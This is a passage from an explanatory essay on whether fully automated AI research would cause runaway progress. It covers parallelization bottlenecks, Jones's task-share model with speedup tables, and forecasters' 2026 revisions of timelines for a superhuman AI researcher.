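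Forethought thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, partly because it finds a ceiling below 30 implausible. That judgement comes from talking to researchers about what they would do with unlimited help, so it is less independent of the interviews than it may appear. Forethought tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software progress could, within a year and without new hardware, have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

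### How much research can happen at once

Most models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

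Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, adds "parallelization technology" to the standard model, meaning whatever lets people or machines divide research into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Examples include accurate simulators, which let engineers test many designs at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. The speed of research is then limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or the ability to use them together. If AI algorithms have been improving faster than the research effort behind them has grown, full automation leads to one of three outcomes.

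| How fast the ability to divide research improves | Result of full automation |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | Progress still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

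A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, which credits Trammell with the idea, shows how much the choice of formula could matter. Suppose the pace of progress rises with the logarithm of research effort instead of a power of it, and a small increase in effort has the same effect today as under the power law with λ = 0.75. Both formulas then fit today's conditions equally well. But with the logarithm, ten million times the effort raises the growth rate from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast, while the power law gives an immediate speedup of nearly 180,000-fold. A 13-fold speedup is only just enough to fit a century of progress into a decade, and the calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

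AI researchers have advantages over humans in working together. A new copy starts with everything its predecessors knew, and copies can share code and results without years of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once. But the copies could be too alike. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some calculations in a training run would also still have to wait for earlier ones to finish, and only faster chips or better methods could shorten that sequence.

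Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs usually slowed past progress more than the difficulty of dividing the work did. Extra specialists sped up German radar and a lack of money slowed the malaria vaccine, which gives this view some support. But research inputs include equipment and funding as well as thought, so human research speed may not have been the bottleneck even if Trammell is right.

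If companies rarely had more researchers than they could use, forecasters have little historical evidence about what happens when they do. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before they start to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination raises that number.

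Faster researchers partly avoid this problem, so it limits the gains from AutomatedCorp's 200,000 copies more than the gains from their speed. Experiments that have to run one after another limit the gains from both.

### The return to intelligence in research

Jones reaches a similar conclusion about bottlenecks with a different model, in which the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. In this model, the parameter θ (theta) corresponds to ρ but describes how separate research tasks combine. An earlier study of how team members' abilities affected the results of their work across hundreds of fields estimated θ at about −1 for the typical field. Amdahl's law has the same value, though Jones also lets the laboratory move its budget to the tasks that remain slow.

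Suppose that machines currently take a third of a laboratory's budget, and that they become infinitely productive. If they also take over some of the tasks that people do now, the speedup is:

(2/3 × share of today's human tasks that people still do)^(−2)

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 36 |
| 90% | 225 |

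If an unlimited supply of AI geniuses could do only a quarter of researchers' work, progress would be no more than four times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require machines to do slightly more than half of that work. Jones cites telescopes and microscopes as support. They improved on human eyesight almost without limit, but the sciences that used them did not speed up by anything like the same factor.

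On these assumptions, the formula has no upper limit under full automation, because no human share remains and it treats every machine task as infinitely fast, including running particle accelerators and growing cell cultures. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, and people keep all of theirs, infinitely good AI makes progress 1.44 times as fast. In AI research, the comparable limit is computing power. If experiments took half of a company's budget and everything else became free, progress per dollar would be four times as fast. It would double because the other work took no resources, and double again because the company could spend the savings on chips, provided that someone could supply them.

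Jones therefore expects results to vary widely by field. Automated research could multiply progress enormously in mathematics or software design, where nearly every task consists of thinking, while drug development might speed up only modestly. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that fields would speed up unevenly, but reply that overall progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could still add up to a century's worth. They also think it would be worth doing the equivalent of millions of years of research to design the best experiments, reanalyse old data and simulate experiments that would take too long to run.

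Jones argues against relying on an average because of what he calls a "double bottleneck" in the economy. The slowest tasks hold back each field, and the slowest fields hold back the economy, because people can't replace medicine or housing with better software. This seems the stronger argument if the aim is higher living standards. But if progress means discoveries and inventions, as MacAskill and Moorhouse intend, a few fields could account for much of it.

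Even a small speedup could matter a lot over time. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would multiply living standards about 50-fold in 150 years.

### What forecasters conclude

Experts disagree. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Some expected progress to accelerate until AI far exceeded people. Others expected it to be slower and to level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas, because of bottlenecks such as tasks that are hard to automate. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away contrary evidence. If AI automates more tasks, for instance, sceptics can say that those were the easy ones. The report also describes an intermediate possibility, in which progress may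 be very rapid but people remain central to research because it keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts several times in 2026 as new data came in. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later revised this figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because the length of task AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought.

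By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028.

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In even their most aggressive forecast from less than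 three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4%.

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their methods extend different trends:

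| What the method extends | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, at the recent pace of progress | July to September 2027 |
| Staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speedup from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July to December 2027 |
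| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use recent data from Anthropic and could all be wrong for the same reason. For example, much of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from larger models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Staff estimates may also be unreliable, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

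Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on quantities we could still be missing even if we knew when the first superhuman researcher would arrive. Forethought estimates r from past software progress and the growing number of people who produced it. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive their figure of 620 from American economic growth since 1930, and the low upper limits on the speedup are based on data from factories. In all three cases people did most of the thinking, and the ratio of thought to equipment never changed nearly as much as it would under full automation.
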